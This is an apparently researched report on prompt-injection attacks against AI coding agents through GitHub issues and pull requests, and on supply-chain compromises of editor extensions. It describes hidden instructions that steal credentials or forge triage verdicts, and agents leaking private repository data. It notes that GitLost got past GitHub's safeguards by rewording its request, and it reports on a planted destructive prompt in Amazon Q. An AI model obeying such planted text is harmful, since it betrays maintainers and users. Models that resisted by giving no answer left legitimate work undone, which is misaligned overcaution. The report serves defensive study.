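In September 2026, Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, published a case involving the Shai-Hulud worm and a coding assistant. The public account does not show that hooks were involved. The Hacker News reports that an attacker took over an active assistant session at an unnamed software company. The assistant recommended a Python package that the attacker had poisoned, and someone accepted the recommendation. The attacker installed credential-stealing malware, stole GitHub access tokens and spread the worm to about 100 internal repositories.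 The attacker also poisoned one of the company's own packages, which infected a second employee.

Mandiant has not said when this happened or how the attacker took over the session. The Hacker News found no evidence linking it to the August worm that planted hooks. The case shows that attackers have used an assistant's recommendation to get malware installed, but not how often hook-based infections succeed.

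### Risky settings in public repositories

In *Scanning the Harness* (2026), Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues measured how often public projects contain settings that could help an attacker. The researchers, most of whom work at the software company Red Hat, examined 3,171 GitHub repositories. Of these, 2,660 were "setups" that combined at least two kinds of agent component, such as skills and MCP servers. The other 511 were collections of skills.

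The most common of the three security problems counted was an unpinned MCP package, found in 260 setups (9.8%). A package is unpinned if the configuration file names it without specifying an exact version. The computer may then download whichever version is current when it starts the server. If an attacker takes over the publisher's account and releases a malicious version, a developer could run it without anyone changing the project's settings.

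Pinning a package means specifying an exact version or a digest, which is a short code calculated from the package's contents. This gives people time to review an update before they adopt it. It does not help if the chosen version is already malicious, and the package may still load unpinned packages of its own.

Another 67 setups, or 2.5%, contained broad execution grants, which let an agent run any shell command, or any program in a language such as Python, without asking for approval each time. Such a grant does no harm by itself, but it removes a check that might stop an agent after it has obeyed hostile text. Some skills contained similar grants. In total, 15.4% of setups had at least one of the three problems.

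The percentages depend heavily on which projects are included. Only 1,063 setups configured any MCP servers, and 24.5% of those had an unpinned package. Kapner and colleagues found their repositories partly through lists and marketplaces of agent tools, and they excluded projects that contained only instruction files. The share among all GitHub projects is therefore probably much lower than 9.8%.

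The study also shows that a scanner can misread a setting. The researchers first counted permission to use a common file-search program as a broad grant, because that program can start others. Claude Code's documentation says the permission does not cover this, and correcting the mistake removed 62 findings. A second program, written to check the scanner, had made the same mistake.

Kapner and colleagues call these settings exposures, which they distinguish from exploits. An unpinned package can cause harm only if someone publishes a malicious version, the developer's machine downloads it instead of using a saved copy, and the developer starts the server without a sandbox that would block the damage. A broad grant can cause harm only if hostile text reaches the agent and gets it to act. The researchers examined the files but did not run the projects, so they did not measure how many of these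 conditions held. The 260 setups had a weakness that their owners could fix by adding a version number, but the study does not show that an attacker had compromised any of them.

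## Hidden instructions in issues, pull requests and READMEs

An attacker who cannot change a public project's files may still be able to reach its maintainers' agents by opening an issue.

### Who writes the text and whose agent reads it

Maintainers write a project's README, and visitors' agents read it, for example when a developer asks an agent to add a library to a program. An attack through the README therefore normally requires a maintainer who is willing to harm the project's users. Nakibly and Babo (2026) point out in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that issues, pull requests and comments reverse these roles. Anyone can write them, and the maintainers' agents read them. An outsider can therefore try to trick an agent into misusing the maintainers' permissions, which would make it a confused deputy.

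Many projects run such agents automatically. A triage agent labels new issues and looks for duplicates, a review agent comments on pull requests, and other agents run commands in the continuous-integration system. GitHub starts them according to workflow files, which specify what to run when something happens in a project. In September 2026, *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's ready-made component for running Claude Code, 2,200 to OpenAI's for Codex and 1,600 to Google's for Gemini CLI. These counts do not show how many of the workflows let a stranger's text start the agent.

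A maintainer and an agent can also receive different versions of the same issue. GitHub converts the Markdown source of issues and READMEs into a formatted page that leaves out some of the text, most importantly HTML comments. Projects have long used these comments for harmless purposes, such as advice to people filling in an issue form. Most agents read the source, so they receive the comments too.

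In July 2026, someone opened an issue in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. A maintainer reading the page would have seen only an ordinary bug report about API keys that contain special characters. The issue also contained a hidden HTML comment that told the project's duplicate-finding agent to copy the workflow's GitHub access token to a place from which a later step might publish it.

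GitHub removes HTML comments from issues and pull request comments before passing them to its Copilot cloud agent. It also withholds all comments from people without write access to the project. If a maintainer assigns the agent an issue written by an outsider, the issue's visible text can presumably still reach the agent.

### Attacks on agents connected to GitHub

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack on a developer's personal agent. The agent, running Claude 4 Opus, could access the developer's public and private repositories through GitHub's MCP server. The researchers set up the repositories, put instructions in an issue on a public one and then, playing the developer, asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the private repositories and opened a public pull request containing what it had found, including the name of a private project,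 the developer's plan to move to South America and their salary.

The MCP server had worked as designed. Claude Desktop, the program the researchers used, asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to allow every call. In August 2025 GitHub (2025) added a check to the server that scans tool calls involving public repositories for credentials. This check could catch a leaked key, but not private information such as a salary.

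An automated workflow can have the same combination of permissions with no user present. *GitLost* (Levi, July 2026) describes a leak from GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product that lets teams write automated tasks for an agent in ordinary language. The agent could read the organisation's private repositories and post public comments. Levi's team at Noma Security opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. After an automatic process assigned the issue, the agent posted the README of a private test repository as a public comment. Levi got past GitHub's safeguards against this by trying different wordings.

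An attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent, reached real users. In December 2025 Cline's maintainers added a triage agent that ran Claude. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. Its GitHub token could not change the project's code, but its workflow shared a cache (a store of files that speeds up later jobs) with the workflow that published nightly releases. An attacker who controlled the triage agent could plant altered files in the cache and steal the publishing credentials when the release workflow loaded those files.

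Adnan Khan, the security researcher who describes the flaw in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), reported it to Cline on 1 January 2026. Khan sent several more messages but got no substantive reply, so Khan published the findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February someone used the still-valid token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, the personal agent. That version was available for about eight hours.

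In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) traced the theft to an issue opened on 28 January, before Khan's findings were public. The attacker had probably seen Khan's tests in a public copy of the repository. Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw, since OpenClaw is legitimate software and the rest of the package was unchanged. A researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026) rated the overall impact as low. The impact could have been far worse, because the flaw also exposed the credentials for publishing Cline's editor extension. Khan notes that Cline had recently announced 5 million installs. Cline found no unauthorised releases of the extension.

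Isbarov and colleagues tested workflow agents more systematically by running real workflows in temporary GitHub repositories. They tried eleven kinds of attack on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and nobody approved each run. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack, and on GitHub each attack had the same outcome in all five runs. However, Google's workflow was less protected than the original, because the researchers had changed its trigger to give it access to secrets when outsiders submitted code.

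Reportedly, leading models increasingly resist instructions in issues and pull request descriptions. The most serious attacks instead put an instruction file in a pull request. The workflow loaded this file as guidance for reviewing the same pull request, before anyone had accepted it into the project, and so treated an outsider's text as the project's own rules.

### Searching 142.7 million items

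Demonstrations show what an attacker could do, but not how many people try. Nakibly and Babo, of the security company Radware, searched GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI. They collected all 95.1 million public issues and pull requests created from June to September 2026. They added about 47.6 million items, including comments and older issues, from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. They also examined the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories.

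For issues, pull requests and comments, they extracted the HTML comments and narrowed them down in stages.

| Stage | Items remaining |
|---|---|
| Nakibly and Babo collected the items | 142,716,078 |
| Software found hidden text, ignoring known automatic markers | 4,902,477 |
| A fast language model flagged the text as possibly aimed at an AI agent | 34,448 |
| A stronger model agreed | 13,141 |
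| A comparison with the project's templates ruled out copied text | 5,251 |
| Human reviewers confirmed that the text addressed AI | 2,281 |

GitHub copies a project's issue template, including its hidden notes, into each new issue. Comparing items with the templates prevented 7,890 of them from being attributed to contributors who had not written the hidden text.

The 2,281 findings came from 435 repositories and amounted to about 16 per million items. Most were harmless.

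| Purpose of the hidden text | Findings | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating or instructing a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent announces that it has taken a task |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A developer asks Copilot to write its review in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | 15% | A project tells agents not to fill in a section meant for a person |
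| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 2% | An outsider tells a triage agent to reveal its credentials |

Nakibly and Babo counted text as an attack if it was meant to make another party's agent act against that party. They excluded owners' tests of their own agents and harmless probes labelled as tests. Six of the 43 attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack works. They kept these six because the same services can receive real secrets, so the 43 may include some security research.

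### The attacks they found

The 43 attacks, 39 in issues and four in pull requests, amount to about one in 3.3 million items. Many were carefully aimed. Twenty-four addressed a particular kind of agent that the project ran, usually a triage agent. Nineteen targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic. Nine named the agent's actual tools or output fields, which the attacker must have looked up in the project's workflow.

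The most common goal, in 19 attacks, was to steal credentials or other secrets from the agent. In another eight, the goal was to forge the agent's verdict. In one, the attacker wrote a false note to Microsoft's triage agent, claiming that the issue had already passed review and that the agent must let it through.

The remaining 16 tried to get the agent to do something that benefited the attacker. One, in a feature request for a small Discord game bot, asked the agent to secretly award the requester a million points. Eleven others were copies of an issue that one account had posted in its own repositories, which told any agent working on the problem to star all of the account's repositories first. The number of separate attackers is therefore well below 43.

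READMEs contained even fewer attacks. Nakibly and Babo found text addressed to AI in 107 of the two million, and only four of those were attacks. The four contained just two distinct messages, since each also appeared in a renamed copy of its repository. One told language models to buy BETA tokens. The other told coding agents to download and run a long training procedure without asking the user to confirm, which may have been careless rather than malicious. A further search of 250,000 READMEs in newly created repositories found no attacks. This is consistent with the fact that maintainers write READMEs and few have a reason to attack their own users.

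### Markers that projects leave for their own agents

Two-thirds of the findings were messages from projects to their own agents. In one project, an agent that wants a task posts a hidden claim, waits eight seconds and rereads the discussion. The agent with the earliest claim gets the task. Other messages record progress or tell a review agent what to include in its report. A language model reads the message in 986 of these cases, and ordinary software that manages the agents reads it in the other 533.

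These markers also account for the growth in hidden text. From June to September 2026, the rate of all findings rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new issues and pull requests, while the rate of coordination markers rose from 1.9 to 10.1. Without the markers, the rate would have been about 5.2 in June and 5.3 in September, although it was higher in August. There were 15 attacks in June, including the eleven copies of one issue, then 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September. The doubling in the rate of findings is therefore not evidence that attacks are becoming more common.

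Five projects produced 56% of the coordination markers, and the median project that used them had one star. But the practice is spreading. In September, 69 projects posted these markers in new issues and pull requests, up from 11 in June.

The markers give attackers a new opportunity because anyone who can comment on an issue can type an identical one. Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers, in ten projects, that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. If the software acts on such a marker without checking who posted it, an outsider might be able to approve their own change. The researchers did not test whether the software checks this, and they found no attack that copied a project's real marker. They recommend that projects check the author of every marker and grant permissions only through signals that maintainers alone can set.

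### Replaying the attacks

Nakibly and Babo then gave the 43 attacks to Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and to GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. Each model played the kind of agent that the attack targeted. The models' tools, including a command line, were imitations that recorded requests without carrying them out.

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, obeyed all or part of eight of the 43 attacks (19%), while the other four models obeyed none. Luna followed four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict, four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets and none of the other 16. Leaving out the eleven copies of one issue raises its rate to 25%. Luna's result may be the most relevant one for triage, because small models are cheap to run and therefore a natural choice for an agent that has to process every new issue.

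Some of the resistance came from models giving no answer, which stops the attack but leaves the legitimate work undone. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 22 of the 43 runs, and Sonnet 5.5 in 16.

Zero failures in 43 single attempts does not prove that a model is immune. A model with a 5% chance of failing each time would still have about an 11% chance of resisting all 43. The replay also used each attack exactly as its author had posted it, whereas Levi kept rewording the GitLost request until it worked. Still, the results are consistent with real progress, since the older Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted command every time Khan tested the Cline attack on it.

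None of the models obeyed an attack after the researchers removed the HTML comments. The design almost guaranteed this result, because the hostile instructions were in the comments and the researchers counted an action as obedience only if the model did not take it without them. The test does confirm that the visible parts of these issues were harmless, but it is no evidence that the filter would stop an attacker who writes instructions in visible text. Removing every comment would also delete the projects' own markers and notices, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing only hidden text that outsiders wrote.

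### Why most apparent attacks were false alarms

The stronger language model had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items sent to human reviewers as attacks. The reviewers confirmed 32 of those, or about 3%. Another 101 were projects' instructions to their own agents, 56 belonged to the other two harmless categories, and the remaining 830 did not count as findings. The reviewers also found 11 attacks that the model had labelled as attempts to steer an agent's writing, which brought the total number of confirmed attacks to 43.

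A study that relied on the model's labels would therefore have reported about 24 times as many attacks as the reviewers found. This is partly because attacks are so rare, which is also a problem for detectors of poisoned rules files. The model also lacked information that the reviewers had, such as the visible part of the issue and the author's history.

Searching for suspicious phrases worked no better. After the researchers excluded text from repository owners and AI review tools, 123 candidates remained in one month of GitHub data, and 116 were false alarms. Many were vulnerability reports or discussions that quoted an attack, and others used a phrase such as "new instructions" by coincidence.

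Manual review could correct these false alarms but could not recover attacks the language models had already discarded. The figure of 43 is therefore a minimum, even for hidden text in the items the researchers collected.

### What the count leaves out

The Cline attack is not among the 43 because the census counted only hidden text, and the attack's instructions were visible in the issue's title. Bargury found that the attacker changed the title to "user error" about five minutes after opening the issue, which has since disappeared from GitHub. Instructions that are visible only briefly may still work when an agent starts on an issue as soon as it arrives.

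The census also leaves out private repositories, program code and instruction files. It found no attacks in comments, but this is weak evidence that there are none, because the comments came only from GH Archive, which by August 2026 held about 2% of the issue volume in the researchers' own collection. That collection would also lack any issue that its author deleted before the researchers fetched it.

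Hidden text aimed at ordinary automation was also outside the study's scope. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises a report by The Register about one such campaign, which Radware discovered. Someone posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments containing hidden shell commands to 61 projects, most of them within 43 minutes on 1 September 2026. The commands could run only where a workflow inserted the text directly into a script, and Radware found evidence of this in two cases. The campaign involved no AI, and it alone produced almost twice as many hostile posts as all the attacks in the census, which covered about a year.

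The risk varies widely between projects, so the average of one attack in 3.3 million items is a poor guide to any particular one. Most projects have no agent reading strangers' issues and face almost no risk of this kind. Gemini CLI, by contrast, received four of the 43 attacks between March and August 2026. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in a single sequence, and the last of the four attacks was number 28,901. At least one in about 7,200 of Gemini CLI's items was therefore an attack, more than 400 times the average rate. A single successful attack on a project like this could also affect everyone who installs its next release.

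Posted attacks can remain dangerous for a long time. When Nakibly and Babo checked again on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 were still online with their hidden text intact. Seven of the eight deleted issues had disappeared along with the repositories of the account that posted them, and only one targeted project had removed an attack. Maintainers had closed some of the other issues, but closing an issue doesn't remove its text, so an agent the project adds later could still read it.

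## How editor extensions become dangerous

An editor extension's code runs with the developer's permissions whenever the editor loads it. Someone who controls an extension therefore doesn't have to wait for an agent to read and follow their instructions, as an outsider who plants text in an issue does.

### How editors run and update extensions

VS Code runs extensions in a separate process called the extension host. According to VS Code's *Our Approach to Extensibility*, this is for performance and compatibility. Extensions also can't directly access the structure of the editor's window. These limits protect the editor from its extensions, but they don't protect the developer's files.

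VS Code does not ask developers to approve what an extension can access, as a phone does before an app can use the camera. A developer cannot restrict an extension to a single folder or run it without network access. *Developers Are Victims Too* (2024), a study of the extension ecosystem, calls this "a lax security architecture".

The developer decides whether to trust an extension's publisher. Since version 1.97, VS Code has prompted users to confirm that trust the first time they install an extension from a third-party publisher. According to Microsoft, this confirmation also covers the publishers of any other extensions that the extension depends on. VS Code automatically treats publishers as trusted if their extensions were already installed.

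Microsoft does most of its checking before an extension reaches users. Its marketplace scans each new extension and update with several antivirus engines, and runs extensions in an isolated virtual machine to observe their behaviour. It also signs each package so that VS Code can detect changes made after publication. A blue tick means that the publisher controls a particular web domain and has been in good standing for at least six months, but it doesn't show that the code is safe. When Microsoft confirms that an extension is malicious, VS Code removes it from users' machines automatically.

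VS Code also updates extensions automatically by default, which delivers fixes quickly but can deliver malicious code just as quickly. It doesn't show the trust prompt again for updates.

Cursor, Windsurf, Trae and Google's Antigravity are modified versions of VS Code, but Microsoft's licence bars them from its extension marketplace, according to Koi, a company that sells protection against malicious extensions. They rely instead on Open VSX, a registry run by the Eclipse Foundation. Cursor serves copies of Open VSX extensions through its own marketplace. The same extension name can therefore refer to different files in different editors, and Microsoft checks only the files in its own marketplace.

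### Three kinds of failure

A vulnerable extension comes from an honest publisher but contains a mistake that an outsider can exploit. A malicious extension is one that its publisher designed to work against its users. A tampered extension comes from an honest publisher, but an attacker has altered one of its releases.

What a developer can do depends on whether an extension is malicious, vulnerable or has been tampered with. Checking a publisher's history may expose a malicious extension, but it helps little against tampering, because the attacker is exploiting the publisher's good reputation. Updating promptly fixes a vulnerable extension once a fix exists, but it also helps a tampered release spread.

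### Flaws in four popular extensions

On 17 February 2026, the company OX Security disclosed flaws in four extensions that together had more than 128 million downloads. The table is based on Infosecurity Magazine's *Flaws in Popular Software Development App Extensions Allow Data Exfiltration*.

| Extension | Downloads | What the attack required | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live Server | Over 72 million | The developer followed a malicious link while the extension was running | Steal files from the machine |
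| Code Runner | Over 37 million | The attacker talked the developer into changing a settings file | Run any code |
| Live Preview | Over 11 million | The developer visited a malicious website while the extension was running | List and steal files |
| Markdown Preview Enhanced | Over 8.5 million | The developer previewed a malicious Markdown file | Scan the local network and send data out |

Live Server and Live Preview run a small web server on the developer's machine so that the developer can see a web page while editing it. Only that machine is supposed to use the server, but the developer's browser runs there too, and a hostile page can make the browser send requests to the server. A developer could lose files by clicking a link, without installing anything new or opening an unfamiliar project.

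OX Security had been trying to contact the maintainers since July and August 2025 and had received no reply. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in its Live Preview extension that September without announcing it. OX Security considered the other three flaws still unpatched in February, so users could not protect themselves against them by updating.

The number of exposed developers is smaller than the 128 million downloads, because one person may download an extension several times and each attack worked only under the conditions in the table. Code Runner's flaw looks the least serious, because an attacker who can persuade someone to change a settings file can often persuade them to run a command. OX Security showed what attackers could do with the flaws, but the coverage includes no reports of thefts.

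### MaliciousCorgi

Koi gave the name "MaliciousCorgi" to two AI assistants in Microsoft's marketplace, ChatGPT - 中文版 (1.35 million installs) and ChatMoss (150,000). Both answered questions about code, explained errors and completed lines as the developer typed. For completion, they sent about 20 lines around the cursor to a server, which is normal for this kind of tool.

Koi found that the same extensions also contained identical code for collecting much more. Whenever a developer opened or edited a file, the extension read the whole file and passed it to a hidden tracking page. The operator's server could also make the extension collect and send up to 50 files from the project, of any type except images, even if the developer had not opened them. The tracking page also loaded four commercial analytics services, which can identify a device and record how someone uses it. The data went to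 servers in China, and the extensions did not disclose this to users.

Koi's claim that the operator "harvested" the projects of 1.5 million developers overstates the evidence. The figure counts installs, and Koi's analysis of the code cannot show how often the server requested files or what anyone did with them. Koi also guesses that the operator used the analytics to choose whose files to take, but presents this as only one possibility.

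The collection still went far beyond what the product needed. The server-triggered collection ran even when the user had not asked the assistant anything, though the whole-file uploads may have been a clumsy way to give the model more context. Both extensions were still available when Koi published its findings, so Microsoft's scans had apparently not identified them as malware.

### Counterfeits and unclaimed names

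Between 26 July and 1 August 2026, 77 counterfeit extensions appeared on Open VSX. Each used the names of a real extension and its publisher but came from an account that owned neither. The copied publisher names included AMD, LEGO Education, a US federal agency and Microsoft's marketplace. *Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest Private Repo and CI Data* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the findings of Manifold Security, which discovered the extensions.

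All 77 extensions contacted the same web domain. Most sent little more than the computer's name. The other 19 also sent the username, details of the editor, and facts about the open repository, such as the organisation that hosted it and its latest change. On a continuous-integration server, they could send the full name of a private repository.

The descriptions of those 19 extensions disclosed nearly all of this. Each had a "Telemetry" section that listed most of the fields and stated that the extension took no source code or credentials, which Manifold confirmed by checking the code. But the section also falsely stated that the extension sent only the names of continuous-integration settings and never their values, which included the private repository names.

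Apart from this, the counterfeits only displayed a tick in the status bar and had one command that opened a message box. Unlike MaliciousCorgi, which offered a useful product and hid its data collection, these extensions disclosed most of their data collection but offered no product. They were malicious because of their false identity, since people who thought they were installing AMD's extension had not agreed to send data to a stranger.

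The operator's purpose is unclear. A list of organisations whose machines install a certain extension by name would help someone plan a more harmful attack. The code also seems built for a long operation, since it kept trying to send its data for seven days and could look up a new address in a DNS record if all the others failed. Open VSX removed the packages on 3 August, but the operator's servers were still running two days later.

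An attacker may also be able to claim an unregistered name that an editor already recommends, instead of copying one in use. VS Code recommends extensions based on what a developer is doing. For example, it suggests the Azure Pipelines extension when a developer opens an Azure Pipelines file. The companies that built editors from VS Code copied its list of recommendations along with the code. Some of the recommended extensions existed only in Microsoft's marketplace, and nobody had registered their names on Open VSX. Anyone could have registered one of those names and uploaded malware, which the editor would then have recommended.

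Koi's researchers registered six of these names before an attacker could and uploaded empty extensions clearly labelled as placeholders. More than 1,000 developers installed them. The PostgreSQL placeholder alone, which the editors recommended to anyone with that database on their machine, had over 500 installs. The labels evidently did little to deter people after their editor recommended the extension.

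Koi reported the problem in late November 2025. Cursor fixed it within about a week. Google twice closed the report as "won't fix", then accepted it and finished the fix on 1 January 2026. Windsurf never replied. The Eclipse Foundation checked the other names on the editors' lists, which closed this gap for every editor that uses Open VSX. That check did not stop the counterfeits that appeared seven months later, whose names already belonged to real extensions.

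### Amazon Q

In July 2025 an attacker added code to Amazon Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant for VS Code, and Amazon shipped the code to users. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the incident to an access token in the extension's build system that had broader permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to change the extension's public source code, and an automatic process included the change in version 1.84.0.

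TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* (2025) reports that the Amazon Q extension for VS Code, which had nearly a million installs, was maliciously changed on 13 July. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) describes how the new code started Amazon's command-line agent with a prompt to delete the contents of the machine and the user's cloud resources. The code failed because of a syntax error, and AWS found no changes to customers' systems. AWS withdrew the compromised version and replaced it with 1.85.0.

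The malicious code passed through Amazon's release process and reached developers' machines, where it would have run if the attacker had been more careful.

### Nx Console and the GitHub breach

Nx Console is an extension for managing software builds, not an AI product. On 18 May 2026 an attacker published a malicious version, 18.95.0, that stole credentials. Hsu's *Postmortem* (2026) gives an unusually full account of how this happened.

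A week earlier, on the day TeamPCP released the Mini Shai-Hulud worm, one of Nx's contributors had installed the packages for an unrelated project. One package was malicious and had been online for 77 minutes. The project was configured to block packages less than seven days old, but it also required an older version of the package manager that did not support this setting and ignored it without warning. The malware found the contributor's GitHub token and was using it within 74 seconds. At that time any core contributor could release Nx Console on their own, so the attacker needed only one person's access.

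The malicious version passed Microsoft's automatic checks and went live at 12:30 UTC. Six minutes later, a maintainer received the email that Microsoft sends after every upload and realised that nobody had planned a release. The version was gone from Microsoft's marketplace by 12:48. It stayed on Open VSX until 13:09 because Open VSX sends no such email and the maintainer thought of that marketplace only afterwards.

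Microsoft counted 28 installs, but Nx measured about 6,000 activations. An extension can activate more than once on a machine, so the number of activations is not the number of victims. Hsu suggests that Microsoft's figure may leave out updates. If so, automatic updates spread the malicious version far more widely in those 18 minutes than new installs did.

One victim worked at GitHub. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) confirms that a "poisoned VS Code extension" compromised the employee's device and that the attacker copied internal repositories. The attacker claimed to have about 3,800, which GitHub considers consistent with its findings. GitHub found no evidence that the attacker accessed customers' own repositories, but some of the internal repositories contained excerpts from support conversations. As a precaution, GitHub replaced the key it uses to sign Enterprise Server, the version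 of GitHub that companies run themselves.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) identifies the extension, which GitHub's post does not name, as Nx Console 18.95.0. Help Net Security's *TeamPCP breached GitHub’s internal codebase via poisoned VS Code extension* (2026) attributes the breach to the group behind the worm.

### The Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

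On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace served altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. An attacker had replaced files in the cache from which Cursor delivers extensions. Anthropic's own release and the copy on Open VSX were unaffected.

Cursor's *Security notice*, published that day, named only version 2.1.313. The company's fuller account of 13 November, *An update on our recent security incident*, also lists 2.1.312. A user with 2.1.312 who read only the first notice could have concluded that the warning did not apply to them. Based on requests for the affected files, Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 users received a malicious copy. The number of compromised machines may be lower.

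The altered extension tried to give the attacker lasting remote access through SSH. It added the attacker's key to the machine's list of accepted keys and tried to switch on the SSH service. It then tried to connect to the attacker's server so that the attacker could log in through that connection. A background script repeated the attempt about once a minute and could keep running after the developer uninstalled the extension. The extension also sent the attacker the computer's name, the username, the developer's Git email address and the names of environment variables.

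Cursor says the remote login would usually fail because the malicious code contained errors and because switching on the SSH service takes administrator rights, which the editor normally doesn't have. The need for administrator rights didn't protect developers who had already switched the service on, though the errors might still have prevented a login. Even where the login failed, the attacker's key and the background script remained on the machine, and Cursor told affected users to replace every credential the machine could reach.

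The attack began with recorded agent sessions that Cursor had shared with Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for it. Fireworks exposed the access key. The recordings came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, and a few contained passwords or keys that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used these passwords and keys to get into some of Cursor's internal tools and found more credentials there, including the one that gave access to the extension cache. Fewer than 0.05% of users had sessions in the exposed data, but the attacker was able to use it to start an attack on people whose sessions were not in it.

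Signatures like Microsoft's are meant to detect changes made to a file after publication, as happened here. They could not have caught the malicious versions of Amazon Q or Nx Console, because the harmful code was already in both packages when they went through the normal release process.

### What AI adds

An AI assistant has a good reason to read code and send it elsewhere, so uploading every source file a developer opens can look like ordinary work, while the same traffic from a spelling checker would seem odd to anyone monitoring the network. To detect abuse, a reviewer has to know how much code the product needs and when, which is how Koi could tell the 20 lines for autocomplete from the rest of the uploaded code.

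AI extensions also contain, or can start, an agent that accepts instructions. The attacker who altered Amazon Q could have written an ordinary script to delete files, since the extension already had the necessary permissions. The attacker instead used a prompt, which left the exact commands to a model that could adapt them to each machine. An antivirus engine also might not recognise an English prompt as destructive. A model can refuse such a prompt, but because of the syntax error, nobody found out what Amazon's agent would have done.

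An outsider can sometimes instruct the agent in a legitimate extension too. In October 2025, AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that two of its assistants had prompt-injection flaws and could run certain commands without asking the user. An attack required the developer to have a chat open and use one of those commands on a malicious file. Amazon Q has also had conventional flaws. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes one in which commands from a project's settings could run as soon as the user trusted the folder.

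Agents can also make old weaknesses easier to exploit. The Code Runner attack depends on a person changing a settings file, but an agent that has followed instructions in hostile text might make the change instead, as in the IDEsaster attacks. According to Manifold, counterfeit names pose a similar problem because setup scripts and agents increasingly install extensions by name, without anyone seeing the listing or the banner that marks an unverified publisher.

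Malicious extensions can also target the files of AI coding tools. StepSecurity, a company that analysed the malicious version of Nx Console, found that it searched for Claude Code's settings file. It also looked for SSH keys, cloud credentials, npm tokens and the contents of any open password manager session, so a developer who had never used an AI tool would still have lost nearly everything it was after.

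Most of the harm in these cases did not depend on an AI model. Nx Console contained no AI, yet its case led to the most serious known result, the theft of GitHub's internal code. The backdoor in the altered Claude Code extension never used Claude and would have worked just as well in an unrelated tool. MaliciousCorgi also used ordinary code to collect files, 50 at a time, but its AI assistant gave the operator an explanation for sending source code to a server.

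## What surveys of extension marketplaces measure

The incidents in the previous section show what a dangerous extension can do, but not how many extensions are dangerous. Researchers have scanned whole marketplaces to find out. Their estimates range from about one extension in 2,000 to one in 12, mainly because they counted different things.

### Four quantities

Marketplace surveys measure four quantities:

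- Capability is what an extension's access would let it do, whether or not it does it.
- Suspicious behaviour is anything in an extension's code or activity that matches a warning sign the researchers have chosen.
- A confirmed vulnerability is a flaw that someone has exploited in a working test.
- Confirmed malice means that a reviewer has examined an extension and concluded that someone designed it to harm its users.

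Every VS Code extension that contains code can do whatever the user's account allows, so knowing what an extension can do is little help in judging whether it is malicious. Looking for suspicious behaviour narrows the search, but legitimate extensions show many of the same signs.

News reports sometimes misstate what a survey counted. In 2024, SC Media ran a heading about "nearly 1,300 malicious VSCode extensions" above a passage about 1,283 extensions "with known malicious dependencies". A malicious dependency is a strong warning sign, but the extension may never run the harmful code, and its publisher may not know it is there.

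### UntrustIDE

In *UntrustIDE* (2024), Lin, Koishybayev and colleagues looked for non-malicious extensions that an outsider could exploit. They downloaded all 43,436 extensions in Microsoft's marketplace in January 2023. Only 25,402 contained program code, and many of the rest were colour themes or collections of code snippets.

The researchers found 5,112 extensions that accessed files, 4,074 that accessed the network and 1,902 that could run shell commands. The other extensions with code had the same permissions but did not visibly use them.

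They then applied taint analysis, which follows data through a program from a point where an attacker could supply it to a point where it could do damage. They chose four entry points: a project's settings, its files, replies from the network, and requests to a web server that the extension runs. The three dangerous operations they chose were running a shell command, executing text as JavaScript, and writing a file. Pairing each entry point with each operation gave 12 rules.

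A match does not prove that an attack is possible, since the extension may check or change the data on the way. Lin and colleagues therefore tried to build working attacks, and managed to run their own code through 21 extensions with over 6 million installations in total. All 21 attacks started from a project's settings or files.

| Route of the attack | Extensions left after automatic filtering | Extensions checked by hand | Working attacks |
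|---|---|---|---|
| Project settings to a shell command | 389 | 27 | 7 |
| Project settings to JavaScript | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Project files to a shell command | 75 | 26 | 4 |
| Project files to JavaScript | 34 | 34 | 4 |

Git Graph, which draws a project's history, accounted for 5.1 million of the installations. It read the location of the Git program from the project's settings and ran whatever it found there, so a malicious repository could substitute its own script.

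The true number of exploitable extensions was probably well above 21. The researchers checked only the 27 most popular of the 389 extensions in the first row, and 7 were exploitable. If the same share held for the other 362, about 94 more would be exploitable. This estimate is rough because less popular extensions may be better or worse written.

The rules also covered only some kinds of attack. None of the 12 covered websites stealing files, which the Live Server flaw described in the previous section allows. *VS Code extensions with 125M+ installs expose users to cyberattacks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers later confirmed that flaw and three others in Cursor and Windsurf as well.

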